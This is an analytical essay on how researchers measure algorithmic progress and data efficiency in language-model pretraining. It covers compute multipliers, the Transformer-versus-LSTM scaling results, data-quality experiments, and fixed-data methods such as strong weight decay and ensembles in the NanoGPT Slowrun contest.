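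Longer reasoning by gpt-oss-20b, and any distillation from larger models, make the gain over GPT-3 look too large. Overtraining makes it look too small, since gpt-oss-20b is a much smaller model. The comparison is also not evidence that data efficiency rose, because under the 6ND rule, a model with far fewer active parameters and the same training compute must have processed far more tokens.

Magic, a company that develops coding models, makes a more dramatic claim in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (8 September 2026). It says it matched the pre-trained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest openly released models, with about 50 times less compute. Magic trained several models with its own recipe, using from about 10²¹ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and fitted a curve to their losses on held-out text. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute the recipe would need to equal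 each rival model's loss.

Overtraining explains only a small part of that factor. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 675 per active parameter, so it was not trying to minimize training compute. By the Hoffmann formula, a model of the ideal size could have reached the same loss with about 20 percent less compute. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, that model would need about a third of the compute V4 Pro used. These figures are rough because the formula describes models that use all their parameters for every token, which V4 Pro does not, but neither reduction is close to a factor of 50.

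The gain depends heavily on the text and on the comparison model. Magic reports a factor of 48 over DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code, 21 on mathematics papers and 127 on written-out solutions to mathematics problems. The factor for those solutions is only 15 over NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research, and it chose its training data accordingly.

Nobody outside Magic has confirmed any of this. The company ran the tests itself on private text and has not yet released the model. It asked another company, Fireworks, to check the rival models' scores, but not its own model's. Magic gives the total training compute for its runs but not the number of parameters or tokens, so outsiders can't tell whether the model needed less text. It attributes its results to tens of changes to the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters),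 the training objective and the selection of data, but doesn't separate the effect of data selection from that of the other changes.

Magic's results also show that models with similar pre-training loss can perform very differently after further training. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the Magic model that had matched DeepSeek's pre-training loss solved 31 percent of a private set of competition problems, while DeepSeek's finished model solved 65 percent. A Magic model with ten times the pre-training compute solved 72 percent. Magic presumes that its rivals used orders of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning than it did, but without their figures it can't calculate how much of its fiftyfold saving would remain if all training were counted.

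## Retraining older recipes on older and newer datasets

Whitfill objects to the regressions because developers decide how much compute each method gets. Researchers can make that decision themselves by training the models. They rebuild an old recipe (the architecture, optimiser and settings used in, say, 2019) and a newer one, train both on the same text with several amounts of compute, and read the new recipe's compute multiplier off the two curves. They can find a multiplier for the data in the same way, by keeping the recipe fixed and changing the corpus.

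The design has two weaknesses. First, the runs are small. The largest described below used 10¹⁹ operations, about 50 million times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Second, researchers have to decide which settings count as part of the old recipe. An old method looks worse with the settings its users had at the time than with settings found later, and there is no rule for which comparison is fair.

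### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 8-month halving time of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and retuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) after each replacement. They trained every model on C4, a collection of web pages, with 20 tokens per parameter. The multipliers compare the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

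| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising the inputs of each layer instead of its outputs | 1.87× |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44× |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of the older layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| One learning-rate schedule instead of another | under 1.05× |

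Analysts usually assume that efficiency gains from separate components multiply, so that a 2× improvement and a 3× improvement make 6× together. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with a "Retro" Transformer that combines four older components. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured 1.33 times. They suggest an analogy with cars, in which a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping parts one by one exaggerates how much each part contributed.

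The size of this shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, but comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. With either figure, the measured improvements come to less than 10× at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other people's papers that the innovations they did not test add less than another 10×, which leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained.

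### Improvements that grow with scale

They attribute this to a few improvements that are worth much more in large models than in small ones. The main example is the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, while a Transformer can look directly at every earlier token in its window.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. They fitted each design's best losses with

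L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain for an ideal model. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two formulas to the same loss shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The multiplier therefore grows with the power 0.39, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

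The Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations, and 29× at a loss of 4.4, which takes it about 3 × 10¹⁶. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3× and 26×.) The fitted curves imply an advantage of 77× at the compute that leading models used in 2017, close to the 60× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. By contrast, the modern and Retro Transformers have nearly the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), and so do Transformers trained with AdamW and with stochastic gradient descent.

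The other scale-dependent improvement is a correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had advised using most of any extra compute for larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the amount of text should grow just as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the compute wasted by following the older advice. They calculated it by assuming that the Hoffmann formula is true, without training models to measure it. By their estimate, a developer following the older advice uses about 1.2× as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ operations and about 7× as much at 10²³.

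This correction raised training efficiency and lowered data efficiency. For 10²³ operations, the older advice was to train a model with about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens. According to the Hoffmann formula, a well-proportioned model reaches the same loss with one seventh of the compute but needs about 380 billion tokens, five times as many.

The current version of the paper estimates the total gain by 2023 at about 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes contribute roughly 1,300×, and everything else contributes about 2.6×. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain.

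If this is right, much of the progress that the regressions attribute to time came from growth in compute. If the field had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then invented nothing else, a regression that attributes any gain beyond the usual effect of scale to the date would still show steady progress, because each larger Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wider margin. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the size of the effect with figures from the paper's first version. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency measured at the growing compute of leading models rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that came from the one-off switch to the Transformer.

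The yearly rate also depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress relative to them is zero. A rate such as "3× a year" is ambiguous without the older method and the amount of compute.

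### How far the curves stretch

The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, but the total applies to models trained with around 10²³. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude, and points out that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the gap between the two exponents. When they varied the gap by 25 percent in either direction and kept the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they varied the gap without fixing the curve anywhere in the measured range, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. Their central estimate fell by half between the paper's two versions, from 6,930×.

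The comparison with 22,000× also understates the gap. Gundlach and colleagues count their gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, but an 8-month halving time produces 22,000× in about nine and a half years and about 93,000× in eleven. Their total is smaller than the eleven-year figure by a factor of nearly 30.

Nobody knows how well a large LSTM could perform, either. Developers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues improved on a historical LSTM by removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This reduced a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap further or change the exponents. They also trained every model on passages of only 128 tokens, and a Transformer's ability to look back directly at earlier tokens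 might well matter more in longer passages.

Some of the missing progress may come from mixture-of-experts models, which the paper counts as a constant gain of at most 2×. Forethought cites one later paper that estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² operations and another that estimates 20× at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but both papers find that the gain grows with compute. If it does, scale-dependent improvements explain even more of the total.

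The paper by Gundlach and colleagues includes no experiments on data. They conclude from earlier work that most common web corpora are within a factor of 3 of each other in training efficiency, although the developers of one corpus, DCLM, claim a 10× gain. Neither figure is part of the 3,360×.

### Millidge's case for data

Epoch AI finds the fast published rates hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model should be about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design and newer forms of attention, but it is hard to see how those changes could produce a gain that large.

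Beren Millidge thinks most of the difference comes from the training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025), he argues that forecasters should split progress into compute, algorithms and data, because "algorithmic progress" has come to mean whatever compute doesn't explain. His main example is Alibaba's openly released Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 even though he considers their architecture and training set-up practically the same. Meta trained Llama 2 on mostly random web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger corpus with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, close to the tasks that benchmarks test. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth.

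He also points to how much AI laboratories spend on training data, which they would be unlikely to buy if it did not improve their models. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply this data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from AI laboratories. The companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build imitation websites where models can practise tasks.

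Spending on data is evidence that data helps, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 is also flawed, because Qwen3's corpus was larger as well as better, and training on a larger corpus takes more compute. Beren describes his own evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and acknowledges that new methods were starting to matter more by 2025, particularly in reinforcement learning.

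Epoch AI is sympathetic but not fully convinced. Some of the regressions still showed very fast progress after attempts to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. On the other hand, models kept improving in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and better data can explain this more easily than scale-dependent methods can.

Gundlach and colleagues account for much of the 22,000× with no contribution from data, but this need not contradict Millidge, because they measure loss on a fixed kind of text and Millidge is talking about benchmark scores. Training on worked mathematics problems can make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting ordinary web pages. Scale-dependent methods could therefore explain most of the progress in loss while data explains most of the progress on benchmarks. Some readers of the paper's first version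 inferred that data could have contributed at most the remaining factor of 3. Fogelson, a co-author, rejected this, saying that the paper does not claim that data fills the gap or that it explains capabilities in general.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* combines both accounts in a rough check. Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning methods and 2.5× from software that makes fuller use of the chips. These factors are guesses, and many other combinations would also multiply to 600.

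### Crossing seven recipes with seven corpora

To find out where the gains come from, Millidge proposed training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published such an experiment. They chose seven public recipes and seven public corpora, one of each for every stage of progress from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpora run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick the web pages most likely to improve a model.

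Patel and Han used five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters and tokens to find the best split for each recipe and corpus. Every run used the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), and every model read passages of up to 2,048 tokens. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss because a model trained on one corpus has an advantage at predicting text from it.

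At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest to the newest corpus gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 (1.51× per year), while switching from the oldest to the newest recipe gave a multiplier of 3.7 (1.24× per year). These results are the best direct evidence for Millidge's view.

Patel and Han also describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, though their evidence for this is stronger for scores than for compute savings. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations and found that a fixed effect for the recipe plus one for the corpus explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the compute savings were also independent, they should multiply, giving 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. But when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the corpus together, efficiency rose by 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years.

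Both results can be true because a compute multiplier depends on how steeply the score rises with compute, as well as on the score itself. In an invented example, a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to the score, the new corpus adds 5.4 points at fixed compute, and the new recipe adds 2.8. A developer could then match the old score with 12× less compute using the new corpus, or 3.6× less using the new recipe. Using both raises the score by 8.2 points, exactly the sum of the separate gains. If the slope is still 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the combined saving is 44×, but if the combination has a steeper slope of 7 points, the saving is only 15×. The 88 percent figure compares scores at a single compute budget, so it can't show whether the slope changed.

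Because of the shortfall, the credit data should get depends on which change comes first. If both separate multipliers start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, a developer who switches to the new corpus first gains 12× and then only a further 1.25× from the new recipe, while one who switches recipes first gains 3.7× and then a further 4× or so from the new corpus. Data contributes more in either order, but its multiplier ranges from slightly larger than the recipe's to nearly ten times as large. The headline claim that data contributed 3.24 times as much falls within that range. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall within model design, where multiplying the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern Transformer predicts 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×.

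The data multiplier also depends heavily on the benchmark. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText in the experiment, although it was released later. It contains medical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Many of the newer corpora were filtered to favour educational or otherwise useful prose, so OLMES suits them, and part of the 12× may come from this closer match between corpus and test.

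The results are also noisy. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once, though they used at least three runs for each point on the compute curves. They tuned little besides the learning rate, and they warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty in the recipe multipliers. GPT-NeoX, a later recipe than GPT-2, scored lower than GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ operations despite having a lower loss on held-out text.

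### From a compute multiplier to a token count

The 12× gain reflects better data quality, not better data efficiency, and the saving is smaller in tokens than in compute. Under balanced scaling, parameters and tokens each grow with the square root of compute, so a 12-fold cut in compute means about 3.5 times fewer tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations can train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, while one twelfth of that compute can train a model of about 83 million parameters on 1.7 billion tokens. These token counts exclude the web pages that a filter processed and discarded to produce the better corpus.

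The recipe multiplier comes closer to measuring data efficiency, because the corpus stays fixed while the method changes. A 3.7-fold cut in compute over six years means about 1.9 times fewer tokens of the same text, a gain of roughly 11 percent a year. The Transformer's 29× advantage over the LSTM means about five times fewer tokens. These figures describe methods designed to save compute. Experiments with a fixed token budget test how much text developers can save when that is their goal.

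### Larger models and synthetic data

Patel and Han doubt that their ratio would hold for models as large as those companies sell. They think a small model gains a lot from careful filtering because it has little capacity to waste on spam, while a large one can train on poor text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, and a bigger corpus of lower average quality may then work better. Overtraining worsens the shortage because it uses even more tokens. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which similarly concludes that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

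The size of the corpora, by contrast, would raise the data multiplier in larger models. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, just enough to train the largest models in the experiment without repetition. A compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁴ operations would go through it about 200 times. Newer corpora are far larger, so at that scale they would have a big advantage over OpenWebText even if their pages were no better. The data multiplier could therefore rise or fall in larger models, depending on whether size or filtering matters more.

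The recipe multiplier is probably too low for large models. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of model research was to make large training runs possible. Large runs can fail because the parameter updates become unstable or the chips run out of memory, and many newer components exist to prevent this. A model trained with 10¹⁹ operations rarely has these problems, so it gains little from those components. They give this as one reason why their joint gain of 1.57× a year is well below the 3× a year from the regressions. They also left out better tokenisers and some methods that help mainly with long texts.

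Patel and Han's experiment didn't cover synthetic data or text written by paid experts, both of which are central to Millidge's argument. Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by choosing better pages from the same archive. Whether data can keep adding 1.51× a year depends partly on how well model-written text can replace human-written text.

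## Experiments and contests that fix the amount of training data

Researchers measure data efficiency directly by limiting every method to the same unique tokens, allowing far more compute than usual, and comparing losses on held-out text from the same source.

Researchers also fix the amount of data to prepare for an expected shortage of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold a year. If these trends continue, developers will have more compute than they can use on new text.

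### From a loss to a data multiplier

To express a new method's lower loss as an equivalent amount of text, researchers train a baseline method on several amounts of text and plot its loss against the number of unique tokens. Then they train the new method on D tokens and use the baseline's curve to find D′, the number of tokens the baseline needs to reach the same loss. The data multiplier is D′/D.

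When the baseline's curve has the form L = E + B/D^β, this works out as

D′/D = [(L(baseline) − E) / (L(new) − E)]^(1/β)

where both losses are for D tokens. With 200 million tokens of web text, the baseline in the experiments by Kim and colleagues reached a loss of 3.75, and they estimated that their best recipe could reach 3.17. Their fitted curves have floors (E) between 1.89 and 1.96 and exponents (β) between 0.23 and 0.24. Taking 1.92 and 0.235, the loss above the floor falls from 1.83 to 1.25, which is a cut of less than a third. The multiplier is nevertheless about 5.1, close to the 5.17 that Kim and colleagues report.

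The multiplier is large because the exponent, 0.235, is small. The formula raises the ratio of the two losses to the power 1/0.235, or about 4.3, so a modest change in the exponent changes the multiplier a lot. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes 11.9 times as much data with the Hoffmann formula's exponent of 0.28, but only 6.6 times as much with the 0.366 that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained from the same experiments. In the example above, the multiplier would be 3.9 with the first of these exponents and 2.8 with the second, instead of 5.1.

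An exponent has to be interpreted together with the floor fitted alongside it. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a baseline curve with an exponent of 0.125 and a floor of only 0.306. Halving the loss above that floor would take 256 times more data, but nobody has achieved an improvement nearly that large. The curves agree much better for small improvements. A drop in loss of 0.26 from the 200-million-token point is equivalent to about 2.2 times more data on the curve by Xu and colleagues, and about 2.3 times in the estimates by Kim and colleagues. A multiplier is therefore fairly trustworthy if someone has trained the baseline on enough text to reach the new loss, as Kim and colleagues did with runs on up to 1.6 billion tokens. Beyond the measured range, the multiplier depends mostly on the choice of formula.

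Even inside the range, the conversion magnifies errors where the curve is nearly flat. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte in the fitted loss could substantially change the implied amount of data, so they read their values off measured curves instead of using fitted formulas.

### The value of repeated text

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues reported in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text for the same compute. Their scaling law counts effective tokens instead of tokens seen:

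Effective data = U + η(D − U)

Here U is the number of unique tokens, D is the total number seen, and η is the value of a repeated token relative to a new one. Since η can't be negative, the law can't account for overfitting, where a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kim and colleagues note that the 2023 study acknowledged this problem and left most overfitted runs out of its fit.

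Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, deal with overfitting by counting repeated tokens in full and adding a penalty to the loss:

Penalty = P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

R is the number of passes, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are fitted constants. The penalty is zero for a single pass and grows with more passes, a larger model or less unique text.

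Chai and Xiong measured how much repeated text is worth relative to new text, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes over the data. For comparison, they trained models of each size for one pass on different amounts of new text. For example, if two passes over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion, the repeated tokens are worth 0.9 times as much as new ones. A second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as new text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models that saw up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten passes for models that saw 300.

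The best number of passes over a fixed corpus fell as models got larger, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Training repeatedly on one portion of the corpus before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repeats out.

According to Chai and Xiong's fit, a developer with 500 million unique tokens should stop at 164 million parameters and about 5.3 passes over the data, because more compute would make the model worse. But they used only one training recipe, and Kim and colleagues had already found that other settings allow much larger models.

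### Regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues first took the usual approach, training models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens and tuning the number of passes over the data for each size. The loss stopped improving at 600 million parameters, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse.

They then strengthened the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so makes memorising harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1. For the two largest models, the best value was 3.2. With this change, larger models kept doing better, and their losses followed

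L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. A single model of unlimited size should therefore reach 3.43, for a data multiplier of 2.29.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of models trained separately from different random starting points, did better still. Three models of 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 200 million tokens, beat 3.43, the best loss a single model could reach at any size. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that each model learns only some of the useful features in its data, so several models cover more of them. An ensemble works best when its members make more passes over the data, with less weight decay, than is best for a single model, even though this makes each member worse on its own.

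The multiplier of 5.17 is an estimate for an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely large models. Kim and colleagues extrapolated the loss to unlimited members for each model size, then extrapolated those results to unlimited model size. The best system they trained, an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiplier of 3.75, and their best single model had one of 2.09. These two lower figures are better evidence of what the methods can do because they come from trained models.

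An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of them, but distillation can recover most of the benefit in a single model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on this text and the original corpus. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit. By the formula above, its data multiplier is about 2.8, and it takes no more compute to run than the ordinary model. The teachers were trained on only the same 200 million tokens, so that count includes all the original data the new model learned from, whether directly or through the teachers.

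The largest multiplier in the paper, 17.5, comes from mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with an earlier project's settings.

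This comparison favours the ensemble because the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't get the smaller training batches, which alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Part of the 17.5 figure therefore comes from better settings that might also have helped the baseline. The figure also covers only the extra mathematical text, not Llama's earlier training data.

### Masked inputs and better-chosen settings

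Later work starts from strong weight decay and looks for further gains. Xu and colleagues tested masked-input regularisation, in which the model also trains on a second copy of each passage with random tokens hidden. It must still predict the next token despite the gaps, so it can't rely too heavily on memorised details of the preceding words. The method adds training compute but doesn't change how the model runs afterwards. On 100 million tokens, it reduced the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, and it helped at every model size they tried. They estimate a data multiplier of 1.28 to 1.34 for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens.

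The improvement in loss is small but consistent across random seeds. The test scores are less convincing. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the baseline scored 45 percent and the new model 55 percent, but guessing would give 50 percent.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) fits rules that use small runs to predict the best learning rate and weight decay for a large one, because developers can't try hundreds of versions of a large run. It also extends the scaling law by Lovelace and colleagues to include the number of models in an ensemble. With the earlier approach, which used the same settings at every scale, the lowest loss on 100 million tokens was 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations. The new rules gave 3.27 with the same compute and under 3.20 with ten times as much.

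That is an improvement of more than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. The main results don't include a data multiplier. The Slowrun contest uses the same corpus and tokeniser, and on its reference curve, lowering the loss from 3.35 to 3.20 would correspond to going from about 4 times the data to about 6 times, if the validation texts are comparable.

### NanoGPT Slowrun

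Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) fixes the amount of data more strictly than any other contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and the lowest loss on a separate validation set wins. Some tracks set time limits of 15 minutes to two hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The main test of data efficiency is the unlimited track, where the only limit on compute is a generous 64 chips for a week.

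The table lists some of that track's records, followed by a later result from Q Labs researchers. The multipliers come from finding each loss on a reference curve for nanochat, Karpathy's small model. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) published that curve with their result in *q0*.

| Date | Main change | Validation loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2026 | One 2.7-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay | 3.402 | 3.9× |
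| 27 February | Ensemble of eight such models | 3.264 | 5.2× |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0× |
| 19 March | Larger models that run some layers several times | 3.045 | 10.1× |
| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 | 12.1× |
| June (*q0*) | 480 saved versions from five long runs | 2.987 | 12.9× |

On 19 March, Q Labs announced that it had reached tenfold data efficiency with an ensemble totalling 18 billion parameters. The first entry is usually given as 2.4×, which would make the improvement look larger than it does in the table. The difference probably comes from a change of baseline. In an online discussion of *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a reader questioned the choice of modded-nanogpt, a model that other developers had optimised for fast training. The reply was that modded-nanogpt also needs much less text than the original NanoGPT.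 A more data-efficient baseline gives a lower multiplier, so figures measured against different baselines aren't directly comparable.

Mandal and colleagues reached 12.9× by getting many models from each training run. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saving a version of the model at the end of each two-pass cycle. Raising the rate pushes the model away from its current solution, so the saved versions make different mistakes. After the first eight cycles, they also trained each version to match the previous version's probabilities. They used about 132,000 held-out tokens to set each version's weight in the combined prediction.

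The entries became more data-efficient but used far more compute, so their training efficiency fell sharply. The first entry took 47 minutes on one machine, and the April record took 68 hours on four, about 350 times as much machine time. Q Labs estimates that one hour on one machine is about 100 times the compute of its single-pass reference run, which puts the April record at roughly 27,000 times. The reference model would need 12 times the text, and probably more parameters, to reach the same loss, but the record would still use hundreds or thousands of times more training compute than that larger run.

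Inference efficiency fell too, because every member of an ensemble has to process every token. Mandal and colleagues found that the 16 most useful versions were nearly as good as all 128 in their main experiment, but running 16 models still takes a lot of compute. They suggested distilling the ensemble into one model, as Kim and colleagues did, but did not test this.

The improvement also appears on benchmarks, though its exact size is uncertain. Mandal and colleagues report a multiplier of 16 on the average of three easy benchmarks. The reference model's average rises by only 0.3 percentage points between 1.4 and 1.6 billion tokens, while the standard error on each benchmark is at least 1 point. Noise alone could therefore change the multiplier by several units.

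### The speedrun

The Slowrun is named after the NanoGPT speedrun. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes the speedrun as a contest to train a language model to a target loss on FineWeb as quickly as possible. The target on the main track is 3.28. Contestants use fixed hardware and have effectively unlimited text.

A speedrun record can fall without any improvement in learning. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the seconds saved by each change and separates engineering from machine learning. One engineering change, a faster program for multiplying certain matrices, saved a second without reducing the number of tokens the model needed. Q Labs acknowledges that the speedrun has produced gains in data efficiency, since using less text is one way to finish sooner. However, the speedrun rules out methods that learn more from each token by working on it for much longer,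 and most Slowrun records rely on those methods.

A newer track of the speedrun comes closer to measuring data use because it scores training steps instead of time. If each step processes the same number of tokens, fewer steps means less text. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, May 2026) reported that AI agents had lowered the record from 2,990 steps, set by humans, to 2,930 after about 10,000 runs. Prime Intellect later described a claim of 2,600 steps, which was still awaiting acceptance. That would be 13 percent fewer steps than the human record, or a data multiplier of 1.15, for training without repeated text. This gain is much smaller than the Slowrun figures, but it comes from better learning procedures at roughly constant compute.

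### Why these multipliers are not a yearly rate

The Slowrun multiplier rose from 3.9 to 10 in three weeks, then took about five weeks to reach 12. Progress usually slows like this after people begin work on a neglected problem. Weight decay, ensembles and distillation are old techniques that developers had little reason to use heavily while new text was plentiful. Applying them brings a large one-time gain.

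Much of the headline 12.9× gain comes from more compute rather than better methods. Mandal and colleagues compare two methods more fairly by giving each 256 passes in total. Eight conventional models reached about 10× and the new method reached about 12×, so the new ideas added a factor of only about 1.2 at that budget. Even this comparison doesn't exactly equalize compute, because the new method runs some layers more often and runs the earlier versions as teachers.

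Different baselines explain another part of the gap between the Slowrun and Stanford figures. The model used by Mandal and colleagues already had a multiplier of about 2.3 over nanochat after a single pass over the 100 million tokens, and four ordinary passes raised it to 4.0. Kim and colleagues, at Stanford University, instead let their baseline repeat its text and tuned the number of passes, so their 5.17× excludes the benefit of ordinary repetition. The difference or ratio between the Slowrun and Stanford figures does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026.

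Earlier studies had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, do better than ordinary models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues saw the same result when they used the usual weight decay. The diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. Most of the apparent advantage had therefore come from poor settings in the ordinary model, although the two models' losses aren't exactly comparable because the diffusion figure is an upper bound.

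Unequal tuning can produce the same problem on a smaller scale. The public run log for *Pre-training under infinite compute* appears to list 64 runs for tuning the standard recipe, 686 for weight decay and 338 for ensembles. Some of this difference is unavoidable because the newer recipes have more settings to tune. Slowrun entrants also submit one improvement after another against the same validation set of 10 million tokens. Chance can't explain a fall in loss from 3.40 to 2.99 on that much text, but it could explain some of the smallest records. The limited track includes improvements of only 0.002 and 0.003, and Mandal and colleagues saw differences of about 0.001 between repeated runs.

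The biggest uncertainty is whether the multiplier holds at larger scales. Kim and colleagues found similar exponents for all their recipes on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, which would keep the multiplier constant as the corpus grows. But DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, 330,000 times the Slowrun's corpus. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a fixed-data comparison much closer to that scale, in which a 3-billion-parameter model was trained for 1 trillion tokens on 50 billion unique tokens. But its baseline is 20 passes over the same text, so it doesn't test whether the gains from ensembles and strong weight decay last.

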